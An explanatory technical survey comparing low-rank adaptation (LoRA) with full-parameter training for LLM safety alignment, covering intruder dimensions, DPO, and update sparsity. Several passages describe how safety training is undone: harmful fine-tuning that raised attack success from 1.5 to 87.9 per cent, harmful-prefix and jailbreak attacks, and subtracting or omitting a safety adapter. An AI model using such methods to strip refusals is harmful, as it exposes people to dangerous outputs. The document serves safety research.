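# Does low-rank adaptation produce shallower and more removable alignment?

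## What adapters are, and what "shallow" and "removable" mean

A large language model is a neural network that produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Its output depends on its weights, which are billions of numbers mostly stored in rectangular arrays called matrices. Developers first fit the weights to a vast body of text. The resulting base model continues text fluently, but it doesn't consistently answer questions or refuse dangerous ones. Developers then use alignment training to teach it to do both.

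Developers can align a model through full-parameter training, which may change every weight, or through low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of added weights called an adapter. LoRA needs much less memory, which makes it attractive to anyone without a large cluster of processors, including alignment researchers. But alignment trained into an adapter might be more likely to fail in unfamiliar cases, or easier to remove, than alignment trained into the whole network. "Shallow" and "removable" each have several senses, and it is easy to mistake evidence for one sense for evidence for another.

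### How LoRA changes a weight matrix

A weight matrix W turns one list of numbers into another. Full-parameter training replaces W by W + ΔW, where the update ΔW can be any matrix of the same shape. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, allowed only updates that are the product of two thin matrices. The trained matrix is then

W' = W + (α/r)BA.

Suppose W has d rows and k columns. Then A has r rows and k columns, and B has d rows and r columns, where r is far smaller than d or k. A turns the k input numbers into r numbers, and B turns those into d numbers. The model adds the result to W's output. Developers choose r, the adapter's rank, before training. *PEFT Integration*, a guide from the model-hosting company Hugging Face, lists 8 to 64 as typical values.

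The constant α sets the strength of the adapter's contribution, and dividing it by r keeps that strength roughly steady when the rank changes. In the experiments behind *LoRA Without Regret*, from the AI company Thinking Machines, learning curves for very different ranks were so close early in training that the researchers suspected a bug. Practice still varies. *A Unified Study of LoRA Variants* (He, Ye and colleagues, 2026) passes on the advice to set α to twice the rank, because with a constant α even a high-rank adapter may converge to a low-rank solution.

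At low rank, LoRA trains far fewer numbers than full-parameter training. For a 4096 × 4096 matrix W, full-parameter training adjusts 16,777,216 numbers. LoRA at rank 16 adjusts 16 × 4096 numbers in A and as many in B, a total of 131,072, or 0.78 per cent of the full count. The saving shrinks as the rank rises and disappears at rank 2048, where A and B together hold as many numbers as W. At rank 4096, the product BA can equal any 4096 × 4096 matrix, so LoRA can express every update that full-parameter training can.

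Before training begins, A holds small random numbers and B holds only zeros. The product BA is therefore zero, so the model initially behaves exactly as it did without the adapter. *BaLoRA* (2026), a recent variant of the method, describes this start as the usual one. Training moves each number along a gradient, the direction of change that lowers the error. If both matrices started at zero, neither would ever change, because the gradient for each matrix contains the other as a factor.

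### Rank and singular values

A tiny adapter shows what the cap on rank amounts to. Let B be the column (2, 1), let A be the row (1, 2), and let α/r be 1. Their product is a matrix with two rows:

| | |
|---|---|
| 2 | 4 |
| 1 | 2 |

For any input (x, y), this matrix outputs (x + 2y) times (2, 1). Every output lies on one line, so the matrix acts in a single independent direction and has rank 1. It maps some nonzero inputs, such as (2, −1), to zero.

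Singular value decomposition (SVD) breaks any matrix into a sum of one-direction pieces of this kind. Each piece has an input direction and an output direction, called its singular vectors, and a singular value, the factor by which it stretches an input along its input direction. The input directions are at right angles to one another, and so are the output directions. In symbols, the matrix equals UΣVᵀ, where V holds the input directions, Σ the singular values and U the output directions. The matrix in the example has one piece. It turns an input of length 1 along (1, 2) into an output of length 5 along (2, 1), so its singular value is 5.

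If the bottom-right entry changes from 2 to 3, the matrix no longer sends everything to one line, and its rank becomes 2. Its singular values are about 5.46 and 0.37, so the second piece contributes little. The squares of a matrix's entries add up to the same total as the squares of its singular values, and here the stronger piece accounts for 99.6 per cent of that total. (The square root of the total is the Frobenius norm, the usual measure of a matrix's size.) Full-parameter training changes nearly every entry a little, so a strict count of directions reveals little about its updates. How quickly the singular values fall is more informative. The same decomposition, applied to the trained weights instead of the update, reveals any strong singular vectors that resemble none of the original ones. Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues (2024) named these intruder dimensions in *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning*.

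### Refusal training and preference training

The choice between LoRA and full-parameter training determines which numbers can change. The direction of change depends on the training examples and the loss, the quantity that training reduces. A developer can combine either kind of training with any examples and loss, but some comparisons treat LoRA and DPO as rival methods. *The Art of (Mis)alignment* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) does so in a study of how chat models lose and regain safety.

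Refusal training is the simpler kind. The developer collects harmful requests, pairs each with a refusal, and trains the model to make that refusal more probable, token by token. The loss is −log π(y|x), where π(y|x) is the probability that the model gives answer y to request x. The harmful answer does not appear in this loss. Preference training adds the harmful answer, so each example consists of a request, a better answer and a worse one.

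The most common form of preference training in the work on adapters is direct preference optimization, or DPO, which comes from Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*. Write y⁺ for the better answer and y⁻ for the worse one. The loss is

L = −E[ log σ( β log( π(y⁺|x) / π_ref(y⁺|x) ) − β log( π(y⁻|x) / π_ref(y⁻|x) ) ) ].

Here π is the model in training and π_ref is the reference model, normally a frozen copy of the model from before preference training. The first ratio is the probability of the better answer under π divided by its probability under π_ref, and the second is the same ratio for the worse answer. The logarithm of each ratio is zero if the probability hasn't changed, positive if it has risen and negative if it has fallen. Subtracting the second logarithm from the first gives a margin, which grows as the model shifts probability from the worse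 answer to the better. The constant β scales this margin, so a larger β means that the model can make the loss small while staying closer to the reference. The function σ maps any number to the range between 0 and 1, and E is the average over all the comparisons in the data.

At the first step the model and the reference assign the same probabilities, so both logarithms are zero, σ(0) is 0.5 and the loss is 0.69. If β is 0.1, and training has raised the log-probability of the better answer by 2 and lowered that of the worse one by 8, the scaled margin is 1, σ(1) is 0.73 and the loss has dropped to 0.31. Most of the improvement in this made-up example comes from lowering the probability of the worse answer. Hugging Face's *DPO Trainer*, the documentation of a widely used training tool, describes this as the typical pattern in practice. Rafailov and colleagues showed from the gradient that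 pairs the model still ranks in the wrong order have the most influence on the weights.

Preference training with full-parameter updates generally requires holding two models in memory, the one being trained and the reference. LoRA makes the second copy unnecessary because the original weights stay unchanged, so switching off the adapter restores the reference model. The *Hermes 3 Technical Report* (2024) gives this as the reason for using LoRA in the preference stage of the open Hermes 3 chat models, and *Fault-Free Profiles and Decision-Level Training for Root Cause Analysis* (2026) relies on the same arrangement. However, if an earlier round of training also sits in an unmerged adapter, switching off every adapter restores the raw base model instead of the model from which preference training started. An older edition of Hugging Face's *DPO Trainer* offers several ways to avoid this, such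 as merging the earlier adapter into the weights first or loading it twice under different names.

### Four meanings of depth

One sense of "deep" concerns how large the weight update is and how many directions it uses (its rank). An update of lower rank can be larger. When Hu and colleagues examined one attention matrix in GPT-3, whose Frobenius norm was 61.95, their rank-4 update had a norm of 6.91 and their rank-64 update a norm of 3.57. Along the directions it used, the rank-4 update was 21.5 times as strong as the original matrix.

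Depth can also mean where in the network a trained behavior is located. A language model passes its input through a stack of layers, each with attention matrices, which move information between tokens, and feed-forward matrices, which process each token separately. A trained behavior might depend on a few late layers or on changes throughout the stack. It might also work through something as compact as the refusal direction, a single direction in the model's internal activity that largely controls whether it refuses. LoRA adapters can be placed on different matrices. Hu and colleagues put them only on attention matrices, but Thinking Machines got clearly better results with adapters on the feed-forward matrices or on all of the matrices. An experiment that finds LoRA weak may therefore have tested only a poor placement.

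In safety research, "shallow alignment" usually refers to how far into a response the effects of training extend. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, call alignment shallow if it changes the model's output probabilities mainly over the first few tokens. They observed this in Meta's Llama-2-7B-Chat and Google's Gemma-7B-IT. The base version of Llama-2-7B gave harmful answers to 68.6 per cent of a set of harmful requests, but to only 2.1 per cent when the researchers made its answers begin with "I apologize, but I cannot". Training can therefore make harmful answers rare by teaching the model little more than how to begin a refusal. *ShallowDefend* (2026) still uses the term in this sense, and trains a model to assess the request before it answers, which spreads the change over the whole assessment.

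Finally, depth can mean generalisation, or whether the behaviour holds in situations unlike the training examples. A refusal habit that covers only the phrasings in its training set is shallow in this sense, even if it occupies many weights. Predicting text similar to the training data well does not guarantee generalisation. In *Procedural Knowledge Is Not Low-Rank*, Dennis, Shabahang and colleagues (2026) taught models to follow multi-step procedures such as booking a trip. The rank-32 LoRA model predicted held-out conversations better than the fully trained one, with a loss of 0.81 against 0.89. But in live conversations with a simulated customer, the LoRA model scored 2.54 out of 5 for carrying out the procedure, while the fully trained model scored 4.11.

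Training can be shallow in one of these senses but not another. A rank-1 adapter on every matrix is shallow in the number of directions it changes, but it is present in every layer. Full-parameter training can change every weight but alter little of the model's output beyond the first words of a refusal.

### Three meanings of removal

An adapter is removable in the literal sense that its owner can leave it unloaded or, after merging it into the weights, subtract BA to recover W. Hu and colleagues presented this as a convenience for switching between tasks. It has no bearing on how firmly the behaviour holds while the adapter is in place, since removing the adapter removes a habit that generalises perfectly as completely as a brittle one. Full-parameter training can be undone in the same way by anyone who has the weights from before and after, because they can compute ΔW and subtract it.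 Whether someone can remove the training this way therefore depends on which files they have. A person with only the merged model has neither BA nor W, so they cannot do the subtraction, and a person who uses the model through a company's website cannot detach anything.

Later training can also remove alignment. Training an aligned model further, on harmful or innocent examples, can weaken its refusals. Qi and colleagues measured an extreme case in Llama-2-7B-Chat, where six steps of training on harmful examples raised the attack success rate, the share of harmful prompts that get a harmful answer, from 1.5 to 87.9 per cent. The original alignment update remained in the weights, but the new training overrode its effect.

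Jailbreak prompts, which are inputs designed to get past a model's refusals, leave the weights unchanged, so the model still refuses later harmful requests that are worded plainly. But a behaviour that fails whenever someone words a request cleverly is removable for practical purposes. This kind of failure is the most closely tied to depth in the response. When Qi and colleagues made the aligned models continue from a harmful opening, the attack success rate rose from near zero to over 50 per cent as the opening grew longer.

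### Which stage used LoRA

Any test of erosion has an installing stage, which trains the behaviour into the model, and a later stage, which may disturb it. Each stage can use LoRA or full-parameter training, so there are four combinations.

| | Later stage: full-parameter training | Later stage: LoRA |
|---|---|---|
| **Installing stage: full-parameter training** | Qi and colleagues on Llama-2-7B-Chat; Shuttleworth and colleagues on sequences of ordinary tasks | Zhang and colleagues on four released chat models |
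| **Installing stage: LoRA** | For example, a customer retrains every weight of a model that its developer aligned with a merged adapter | Shuttleworth and colleagues on sequences of ordinary tasks |

Testing whether LoRA installs a more fragile behaviour requires comparing the two rows within a single column, so that both models get the same later training. A comparison across a row shows which kind of later training does more damage. Shuttleworth and colleagues trained models on one task after another and found that the LoRA models tended to forget more of the earlier tasks. Their comparison runs along the diagonal of the table, where both stages change at once, so it cannot show whether LoRA stored the old tasks less securely or whether the later LoRA rounds disturbed them more.

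Much of the published safety evidence belongs in the upper right-hand cell, because researchers tend to take a finished chat model and retrain it with little compute. Zhang and colleagues found that small amounts of later LoRA training on unsafe examples made three of their four models much less safe; the exception was Gemma 2. LoRA had not installed the safety that was lost, so this result doesn't show that LoRA alignment is weak. If anything, it is evidence against the idea that low-rank updates have only slight effects.

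Real projects do not always fit the table. The installing stage may mix methods, as in Hermes 3, which went through supervised training before its LoRA preference stage. Two rounds of LoRA can mean training the same adapter further, which keeps the total update within the original rank, or merging the first adapter into the weights and training a new one, which lets the total update's rank reach the sum of the two adapters' ranks.

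### Why few trained numbers need not mean shallow alignment

Evidence beyond the figure of 0.78 per cent supports the suspicion about LoRA. In *A Closer Look at the Limitations of Instruction Tuning*, Ghosh, Evuru and colleagues (2024) trained base models to follow instructions, using either LoRA or full-parameter training, and measured how far the output probabilities moved from those of the base model. With LoRA, the shift was concentrated in the first 5 per cent of each sentence and then dropped sharply, while with full-parameter training it was spread more evenly. This looks very like shallowness in the response. The adapter's small size seems a natural cause, because an adapter with little room for new content would learn how to begin and leave the rest to the base model.

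However, the result is weak evidence about alignment. Both methods used the same learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, but Thinking Machines found that LoRA does best at about ten times the best rate for full-parameter training. The LoRA models may therefore have had too little training. Ghosh and colleagues also noted that models aligned with reinforcement learning from human feedback resembled their LoRA models more than their full-parameter ones, so a concentrated shift doesn't show that a model was trained with a small adapter. Their evaluation also excluded the safety questions.

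Dennis and colleagues argue more directly from rank. Full-parameter training on their procedures produced updates with average effective ranks between 761 and 1,026, and the strongest 128 directions held only 43 to 51 per cent of the squared norm. No rank-128 adapter could reproduce such an update, though a quite different low-rank update might produce the same behaviour. Their behavioural scores are the better evidence. The rank-128 adapter scored far below full-parameter training on insurance claims (2.10 against 4.47) and modestly below it on technical support (4.14 against 4.50). They tried only one learning rate for LoRA.

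However, an adapter needs only enough capacity for what it is trained to learn. A rank-1 adapter on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model still has 3 million trainable parameters. Thinking Machines estimated that reinforcement learning on 320,000 graded answers to mathematics problems supplies about 320,000 bits of information, or roughly one bit per answer, and rank-1 LoRA matched full-parameter training in such runs. LoRA also matched full-parameter training on small and medium-sized instruction datasets when the rank was sufficient and the learning rate was tuned for each method. But that second comparison used loss as its measure, and a model with lower loss can behave worse, as the travel-booking models show.

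The number of trained weights limits what an adapter can hold, but whether alignment comes near that limit depends on what refusing requires. Hu and colleagues found rank 1 sufficient for two language tasks but warned that a small rank would not suit every task, giving a new language as an example. If refusing mostly requires recognising harm, which the base model can already do, and attaching a response to it, a small rank may be enough. If it requires judgement over many turns of a conversation, it is more like the insurance procedure, where LoRA did badly.

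## How each method changes the weights

LoRA and full-parameter training can produce models that score the same on a task but have very different weights. Shuttleworth and colleagues compared such models by decomposing each weight matrix before and after training, then looking for a match in the original matrix for each of the strongest singular vectors in the trained one. After full-parameter training, almost every strong vector had a match with a similar singular value. LoRA produced some strong vectors with no match, called intruder dimensions, which might damage what the model learned earlier, including its alignment.

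### Finding an intruder

The test rests on the cosine of the angle between two directions, which is 1 if they coincide and 0 if they are at right angles. Let x₁, …, xₙ be the singular vectors of the original matrix and y a singular vector of the trained one. Then y is an intruder dimension if

maxᵢ |cos(y, xᵢ)| < ε,

where ε is a threshold that the researcher picks. Shuttleworth and colleagues took the ten strongest output directions of the trained matrix, compared each with every output direction of the original, and counted those whose best match fell below ε. They repeated the count for many values of ε and added up the results over all the matrices in the model.

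A vector can match none of the original vectors, even though together they span the whole space. In two dimensions, every direction has a cosine of at least 0.71 with one of the two axes. But in n dimensions the highest cosine can be as low as 1/√n, because a direction can have only a small component along each axis.

Suppose W is a 4096 × 4096 matrix whose singular vectors lie along the coordinate axes and whose singular values run evenly from 0 to 1. Training adds an update 5uvᵀ, where every entry of u and v is 1/64 or −1/64, with random signs. Both vectors have length 1, so the update has rank 1 and norm 5. The trained matrix has a new top singular value of about 5.1. The corresponding left singular vector is nearly u, so its cosine with each of W's original singular vectors is about 1/64 in absolute value, and it counts as an intruder at any reasonable ε.

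Spreading the same norm equally over all 4096 directions gives each a strength of 5/√4096, or about 0.08. By Weyl's inequality, an update cannot move any singular value of the weights by more than the update's own largest singular value, so each moves by at most about 0.08 and the top one stays below 1.08. The inequality does not limit how much the directions change, though. Where singular values lie close together, even a small update can mix their vectors, so only measurement can show whether full-parameter training leaves the strong directions roughly where they were.

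Shuttleworth and colleagues measured this in RoBERTa-base, a small model that they trained on six text-classification tasks, and in 7-billion-parameter Llama models that other groups had trained on mathematics, code or general instructions. LoRA produced intruders at ranks up to 16 in RoBERTa and up to at least 256 in Llama-2. Full-parameter training produced almost none among the ten strongest vectors, even with ε as high as 0.6 to 0.9. A rank-2048 adapter trained on mathematics also had none, which suggests that intruders come from concentrating the change in a few directions and that LoRA avoids them at a high enough rank. The contrast was weakest in the models trained on code, where LoRA and full-parameter training looked much alike when the researchers counted beyond the strongest vectors.

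*VeFA* (2025) also reports intruders in a larger RoBERTa model on six language-understanding tasks. Some layers with few intruders had a large part of their update in new directions, and the reverse also happened, so the number of intruders only roughly measures how much has changed.

The number of intruders depends on the training settings as well as the rank. In a sweep of learning rates on one classification task, Shuttleworth and colleagues found more intruders at higher rates, with similar final accuracy. When they fixed α at 8 instead of setting it to twice the rank, intruders appeared at every rank, and the high-rank updates became more like low-rank ones. A rank-768 adapter had an effective rank (an estimate of how many directions carry most of the update) below 100, against more than 400 for full-parameter training. Freezing A and training only B sharply reduced the number of intruders.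 This suggests that the product BA itself contributes to them, since multiplying two trained matrices exaggerates the directions that are strong in both.

### Whether intruders cause forgetting

In RoBERTa, models with more intruders had also forgotten more, in the sense of a higher loss on text like their pretraining data. The rank correlation was 0.97, and in Llama-2 it was 0.59. A high learning rate could produce both effects, so Shuttleworth and colleagues changed the intruders directly. If the top intruder in a trained matrix W' has singular value σ, output direction u and input direction v, they replaced the matrix with

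W' + (λ − 1)σuvᵀ.

The factor λ scales the intruder, from 1, which leaves it unchanged, to 0, which removes it. With λ at 0.7, a rank-8 RoBERTa model that detects duplicate questions kept its accuracy and forgot 33.2 per cent less. With λ at 0.3, a rank-256 Llama-2 model trained on mathematics forgot 33.3 per cent less, and its accuracy fell by 0.1 per cent. Shrinking an original singular vector of similar strength made forgetting worse, so the benefit was specific to intruders.

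The trained skill did not always survive so well. With the same λ of 0.3, a rank-16 mathematics model lost 15 per cent of its accuracy, and with a λ of 0.1, a rank-1 RoBERTa model lost 18.7 per cent. At low rank, the intruder evidently carries part of the new skill as well as the damage.

Although intruders cause forgetting, the LoRA models had generally forgotten less after a single task than equally accurate models from full-parameter training. The LoRA models forgot more only at high learning rates, where intruders were most numerous.

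### Losing earlier tasks

The order reversed when training continued. Shuttleworth and colleagues trained RoBERTa on six classification tasks in turn. For LoRA, they merged the adapter into the weights after each task and started a new one for the next. They retrained the final classifier before each test, so a drop in accuracy reflected changes in the rest of the network. LoRA and full fine-tuning performed equally well on the first task, but LoRA then lost accuracy on earlier tasks faster at every rank tested, and fastest at the lowest ranks.

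Each LoRA task had added its own intruder dimensions, while the fully fine-tuned model kept most of its original structure. The researchers' explanation is that these dimensions accumulate and interfere with what the model has already learned. If so, the later rounds of LoRA are at least partly responsible.

Other experiments contradict the result itself. In *Low-Rank Adaptation Reduces Catastrophic Forgetting in Sequential Transformer Encoder Fine-Tuning* (2026), BERT, a close relative of RoBERTa, lost an average of 19.9 percentage points on earlier tasks under full-parameter training and only 0.6 under LoRA. But LoRA's final average accuracy was lower, at 59.5 per cent against 64.5, so the LoRA model must have learned less in the first place. Shuttleworth and colleagues, by contrast, had matched the two methods on the first task.

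*A Dynamical Theory of LoRA in Continual Learning* (2026) offers a reason why results might differ. In its simplified network, LoRA preserves the first task better than full-parameter training, unless individual units have already specialised in that task. In that case, LoRA reuses those units and forgets just as much. Large current models can also forget under LoRA. In *LiT* (2026), Qwen3.5-9B's score on summarising meetings fell to 16.3 after eight tasks, while a rival method kept it at 57.9. The comparison did not include full-parameter training, so it doesn't show whether LoRA forgets faster or slower than that.

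### The threshold for an intruder

Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *The Intruder Threshold*, derived a formula for the strength at which a trained adapter first produces an intruder. They multiplied the adapter's contribution by a number s, so that the weights became W + s(α/r)BA. At s = 1 the adapter has the strength that training gave it. The predicted threshold is

s* = θ / ((α/r) σ₁(BA)),

where σ₁(BA) is the largest singular value of BA and θ is a critical strength for that layer. If s* is below 1, the formula predicts that the adapter already has an intruder at its trained strength.

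The value of θ depends only on the original matrix. If W has p singular values σ₁, …, σₚ, and c is the length of its shorter side divided by that of its longer side, then

φ(z) = (1/p) Σᵢ z / (z² − σᵢ²),

D(z) = φ(z) [cφ(z) + (1 − c)/z], and θ = 1/√D(z₀).

Here z₀ is a point just above the largest singular value. The derivation assumes that the update's direction has no special relation to the original singular vectors. For a square matrix, c is 1 and θ simplifies to 1/φ(z₀). In the worked example, z₀ is one per cent above the top singular value and θ is about 0.38. The concentrated update has a strength of 5, about 13 times the threshold, so s* is about 0.08. The spread-out update puts 0.08 into each direction, about a fifth of the threshold.

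Xie and Alanwar tested the formula on 18 adapters of their own, raising and lowering s in each of 9,840 layer scans until they found the real threshold. The formula's prediction was within a factor of two of the real threshold in 82 per cent of the scans. Their rank-256 adapters show roughly how much models vary. The accuracy figures below are for adapters trained on mathematics, and a range in the last column covers more than one adapter.

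| Model | Predictions within a factor of two | Layers with an intruder at trained strength |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2-7B | 70% | 0% |
| FLAN-T5-XL | 72% | 1–4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 79% | 8–17%, with Qwen |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 82% | 8–17%, with Llama |
| Mistral-7B | 82% | 91% |
| Mamba-2.8B | 94% | 45% |
| OLMoE-1B-7B | 98% | 19% |

Guessing each adapter's median threshold for all of its layers scores 83 per cent, slightly above the formula's 82 per cent, but it requires running the scans that the formula is meant to replace. The formula is more useful for predicting which layers will have intruders at the trained strength, where it scored 0.89 (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). Intruders tended to appear at a lower strength than the formula predicted, typically about 67 to 83 per cent of it. Averaging two versions of the formula that treat isolated large singular values differently raised the hit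 rate to 98 per cent. The hit rate was 99.7 per cent on six adapters from outside developers.

Full-parameter training stayed far below the threshold. When Xie and Alanwar trained every weight of Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B on the same data for the same number of steps, the updates spread over roughly 385 and 345 directions. The strongest new direction typically reached 0.005 of the threshold in Qwen and 0.008 in Llama. Tests with artificial updates of equal norm confirmed that the concentration of an update affects whether an intruder appears. An update in one generic direction always produced an intruder, at almost exactly the predicted strength, while one aligned with the strongest original directions never did. A generic update spread over 16 directions had to be three times as strong to produce an intruder.

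The two studies seem to disagree about the effect of rank. Shuttleworth and colleagues found fewer intruders at high rank, but Xie and Alanwar found that the share of Mistral layers with an intruder rose from 49 per cent at rank 8 to about 91 per cent at rank 256. The learning rate is a likely reason. In their RoBERTa runs, Shuttleworth and colleagues lowered it as the rank rose, to keep its product with α constant, whereas Xie and Alanwar kept it at 0.0002 while α grew with the rank. When Xie and Alanwar varied the learning rate for rank-256 adapters on Mistral, none of the layers had an intruder at 0.000025, and all of them did at 0.0008.

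Halving the learning rate from 0.0002 cut the share of affected layers from 91 to 27 per cent. It also cut the rise in perplexity, a measure of how badly the model predicts ordinary text, from 4.71 to 1.12. The model's score on school mathematics was slightly higher than before. Much of the damage that researchers attribute to LoRA in this model therefore comes from too high a learning rate.

### What safety training does to the weights

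All of this evidence comes from classification, mathematics, code, chat and summarisation. Safety training could behave differently, since it may need less new knowledge. *Decoupling Safety into Orthogonal Subspace* (Mou, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) compared LoRA with full-parameter training on about 4,000 jailbreak prompts, using both refusal training and DPO. The models were chat models, including Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, that already had some safety training.

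The first comparison was of the size of each update, measured by its Frobenius norm. In most layers, LoRA's updates were larger than those of full-parameter training, although LoRA better preserved the models' general abilities. LoRA's learning rate was ten times as high, which may account for some of the difference in size. DPO changed the weights less than refusal training did, but the fully trained DPO models went through the data once and the refusal-trained models three times, so this difference can't be attributed to the loss alone.

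Mou and colleagues then measured how far training moved each model's hidden states, the lists of numbers that one layer passes to the next. They compared the hidden state at the last token before and after training, on both harmless instructions and jailbreak prompts. LoRA refusal training moved it less than full-parameter refusal training did on harmless instructions, and more on jailbreaks. This is a good sign for the adapter, because the change is concentrated on the inputs it is meant to affect. DPO moved the hidden state less than refusal training did, in keeping with its smaller updates.

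To explain the pattern, they compared the update's input directions with those of the original matrix. Let V_Δ hold the eight strongest input directions of ΔW, and V₀ the eight strongest of W. The product

V_ΔᵀV₀

is an 8 × 8 table of cosines, and its largest entry measures the overlap. Across the five matrices with the most overlap in each model, LoRA typically scored below 0.1 and full-parameter training above 0.4. LoRA adapters that they trained on finance and code overlapped more with the original directions than the safety adapter did, and reduced general ability more. Mou and colleagues conclude that LoRA puts safety into a separate subspace, where it doesn't interfere with the model's other abilities.

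### Harmless separation or a cause of forgetting

Two groups observed that LoRA adds directions nearly orthogonal to the original ones. Shuttleworth and colleagues treat this as a warning sign, while Mou and colleagues treat it as the reason LoRA is safe to use. Shuttleworth's group compared strong output directions of the trained matrix with all of the original ones, whereas Mou's group compared input directions of the update with only the eight strongest originals.

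Eight directions are a small fraction of the thousands in the matrix. Two random directions in 4096 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 1/64, and the largest of 64 such cosines is about 0.04. A score below 0.1 is therefore close to what an update in random directions would get. The score of 0.4 for full-parameter training is more surprising, because it means the strongest changes partly follow directions that the model already used heavily.

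A low score also doesn't establish that the update is harmless. Mou and colleagues' derivation holds only if the update's input directions are orthogonal to every input direction W responds to. A full-rank square matrix responds to every input direction, so only a zero update meets this condition. An ordinary input also has some component along the update's directions, so the update changes the output. Their hidden-state measurements are better evidence of non-interference, because they come from running the model on actual inputs.

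The strength of the update probably explains most of the remaining conflict. An adapter can point in new directions and still be too weak to create an intruder. Mou and colleagues trained their adapters at a learning rate of 0.00001, which is a twentieth of Xie and Alanwar's usual rate and below the rate at which Mistral had no intruders. Their adapters may well have been too weak to create intruders, but this is a guess because Mou and colleagues did not count them. The two groups agree that after one round of training at a moderate learning rate, LoRA disturbs the model's earlier abilities less than full-parameter training does. The warning from Shuttleworth and colleagues applies to strong adapters and to repeated rounds of merging.

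A model may not have a separate place for safety. *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct* (2025) found that the weight directions that strongly affected safety also strongly affected usefulness, and that harmful and useful prompts activated overlapping regions. These findings are compatible with Mou and colleagues' measurements, which show where an additional safety update lies relative to eight strong directions, but they count against the researchers' stronger claim that LoRA decouples safety from everything else.

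### Preference training changes few weights

Full-parameter training can leave most weights unchanged. *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) compared published models before and after reinforcement learning or preference training. Between 68.5 and 96 per cent of the weights had the same stored value afterwards. For the DPO stage of Tulu 3, an open chat model, the figure was 81.4 per cent at 8 billion parameters and 95.2 per cent at 70 billion. Supervised training left only 6 to 15 per cent unchanged.

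An update that changes few weights can still have a high rank. For example, a 4096 × 4096 matrix whose only nonzero entries fill its diagonal is 99.98 per cent zeros but has full rank. Mukherjee and colleagues found that the sparse DPO update to Tulu 3 had 99.8 per cent of the maximum possible rank. LoRA at an ordinary rank cannot reproduce that update exactly, but rank counts every direction, however small, so it does not show how much of the update the model needs.

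The number of weights that changed depended more on how well the training data matched the model than on the choice of loss. In one case, supervised training on the model's own answers left 91.2 per cent of the weights unchanged, while in another, DPO on unfamiliar data left less than 8 per cent unchanged. Training refusals on answers from a different model should therefore produce a broad update, and training on the model's own preferred answers should produce a sparse one.

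Some of this sparsity comes from rounding. Developers usually store weights in bfloat16, a format with few digits. *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (2026) calculates that rounding erases changes smaller than about 1/256 of a weight. For example, adding 0.00005 to a weight of 0.02 leaves it unchanged. Reinforcement learning uses small learning rates, so many of its changes fall below this limit.

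Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (*The Path Not Taken*, 2025) removed most of the sparsity by raising the learning rate. With a measure designed for bfloat16, they still found 36 to 92 per cent of weights unchanged after reinforcement learning, compared with 0.6 to 18.8 per cent after supervised training. *Sparsity Curse* (2026) confirms this contrast but places most of the changes in the middle layers, whereas Mukherjee and colleagues found them spread almost evenly across layers.

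Zhu and colleagues also found that reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers left the strong singular values and vectors of the original matrices almost intact, while supervised training disturbed them much more. A Llama-3-8B chat model showed the same stability after DPO. Shuttleworth and colleagues found that full-parameter supervised training preserved the original structure well, but they were comparing it with LoRA, not reinforcement learning. Supervised training may disturb the structure more than reinforcement learning but less than LoRA, which would make the two results consistent.

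Zhu and colleagues suggest that this explains why Thinking Machines found that a rank-1 adapter can match full-parameter reinforcement learning. The full update makes only small changes away from the strongest directions, whose effect a small adapter can approximate. They tested this indirectly with PiSSA, a variant of LoRA that starts from the strongest original directions. PiSSA gave no clear gain over ordinary LoRA and often collapsed at higher learning rates. Both tests used mathematics problems, so the explanation is less certain for preference training on safety.

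These results weaken the idea that full-parameter training produces deep alignment because it can change every weight. A fully trained DPO model may differ from its predecessor by a small update that leaves most stored weights and nearly all of the strong directions unchanged. We can't tell from the update's size and rank whether it will hold up under attack or later training.

### Detaching, merging and subtracting

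Removing a separate adapter takes no arithmetic, while recovering a merged adapter or a full-parameter update requires subtracting the original weights from the final ones. If the original weights are public, anyone can go back to them, whichever method was used.

The recovered updates differ between methods. A LoRA update has only as many substantial singular values as its rank, as Mou and colleagues confirmed for ranks from 4 to 20, so someone with the weights from before and after training can usually tell that a developer used LoRA, and at what rank. Merging an adapter into bfloat16 weights makes this slightly less clear, because rounding erases the adapter's smallest changes. The merged model can therefore differ a little from the original model with the adapter attached.

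Subtracting the alignment update is less clean when more training has followed. If alignment added Δ₁ and a later stage added Δ₂, the final weights are W + Δ₁ + Δ₂. Subtracting Δ₁ leaves W + Δ₂, a model that no one has trained. The later stage produced Δ₂ with Δ₁ in place, and might have produced a different update without it. Someone who has only the first and last sets of weights cannot separate the two stages, because the difference between those weights is the sum Δ₁ + Δ₂. The same is true of two merged adapters. Shuttleworth and colleagues recommend keeping adapters for different tasks separate so that intruder dimensions don't accumulate. For a safety adapter, the drawback is that anyone who has the files can leave it out.

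## How much safety each method installs, and whether it holds against new jailbreaks

An adapter that is easy to remove may still make a model much safer while it is loaded. Mou and colleagues gave chat models further safety training with LoRA or full-parameter training, then attacked them with jailbreak prompts from other collections. With refusal training, LoRA stopped most of the attacks and did little damage to the models' other abilities. With DPO, LoRA left the models more vulnerable than full-parameter training did. This shortfall could mean that adapters learn a shallower kind of safety, or only that these adapters learned less from their training.

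### The same prompts under two losses

The training prompts came from SafeEdit, a collection of about 4,000 harmful requests wrapped in 15 types of jailbreak. Each prompt has an unsafe answer and a safe one written by GPT-4, so the same prompts work for both refusal training and DPO. Full-parameter training on safety data alone can damage a model's other abilities, so Mou and colleagues also ran it with 12,000 general examples mixed in. They trained the adapters only on safety data.

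The attacks came from WildJailbreak, with 2,210 synthetic prompts based on real conversations with chatbots, SG-Bench, with 8,652 harmful queries disguised with six known techniques, and SALAD-Bench, with 5,000 items across six broad areas of harm. Llama Guard 2, a classifier, classified each answer as safe or unsafe. The remaining tests cover conversation (MT-Bench, graded from 1 to 10), general knowledge (MMLU), mathematics (MATH-500) and programming (HumanEval). In the tables, the three safety columns show attack success rates in per cent, where lower is better, and the other four columns show scores where higher is better.

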